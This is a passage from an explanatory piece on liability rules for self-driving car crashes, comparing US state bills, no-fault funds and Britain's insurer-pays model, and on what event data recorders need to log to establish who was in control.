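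Bills in other states differ widely. A proposal reported in *Autonomous cars in Iowa would need human drivers under proposed bills* (Hanson, 2026) would make the vehicle's owner liable for crashes. Florida's *SB 1616* (Florida Senate, 2026), as filed, would protect makers unless the injured person had "clear and convincing evidence". A third bill, summarised by BillTrack50, would allow only certain product liability claims against makers of Level 4 and 5 systems. The injured person would have to show both that a reasonable alternative design existed and that the system causes more injuries overall than human drivers. Under that rule, the cyclist on the bridge could lose, however bad the stop was, because the fleet drives well elsewhere. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that legislatures have adopted neither strict liability nor a "reasonable computer driver" standard.

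A no-fault fund would pay injured people quickly, without anyone having to prove who caused the crash, and would protect developers from ruinous claims. Johnson (2021) argues that such claims are too unlikely to justify making a fund almost the only remedy, which might give developers less reason to invest in safety. A fund could reduce this problem by charging higher contributions to developers whose cars cause more harm.

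Britain uses insurance instead. Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) notes that the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 is already in force. Under the Act, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the maker. This seems the best arrangement for the cyclist, who does not have to work out who was responsible. It also keeps pressure on the company at fault, provided the insurer can prove what went wrong.

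### What event records must show

A recorder that logs only whether automation was on at the moment of impact can mislead. In the *Benavides* crash, Autopilot had switched off 1.65 seconds earlier. Koopman's testimony to Congress proposed that makers collect data whenever the computer driver was active in the last 30 seconds. To settle who or what was in control, investigators need to know:

- which mode was active, when it changed, and whether a person or the system changed it;
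- when a takeover demand began, what warnings the car gave, and how the person responded;
- what the system detected, which fallback it chose, and why;
- what remote staff saw, when they answered, and what they told the car to do;
- which software version was running.

The clocks that time the takeover demand and the collision have to agree. Suppose a demand begins at 18:04:10 and the transition period is ten seconds. Under the British Act, the user would normally be immune for a collision at 18:04:19 but not for one at 18:04:21. If the clocks differ by two seconds, the records could implicate the wrong party. The user has to prove that the period had not ended, using data that the manufacturer probably holds. If the user instead claims that the car failed to deal safely with the missed demand, the user needs only some evidence to raise the claim, and the prosecution then has to disprove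 it beyond reasonable doubt.

A record must also cover the whole event. An April 2026 correction to the draft UN regulation required images from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In the Cruise crash, the car finally stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact. If the impact had been the only trigger, the required images would have shown the car begin to drag the pedestrian but not where it stopped.

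CLEPA's *Shaping the standard* (2026), from the European association of car suppliers, warns that excessive recording requirements would raise storage costs and complicate vehicle designs. Suppliers also have a legal interest in what is recorded. The American law firm Warner Norcross + Judd expects better recorders to make it easier to trace a crash to one part, so that the part's maker may bear the liability alone instead of sharing it with the carmaker. The objection about storage is reasonable for continuous video of ordinary driving, but a list of mode changes and takeover demands takes up very little space.

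In October 2026 Britain listed items missing from the UN rules, including the recording of remote termination, in which someone disables the driving system from a distance. If this is not recorded, a car's record might not show whether the car stopped because of a fault or because its operator had switched the system off.
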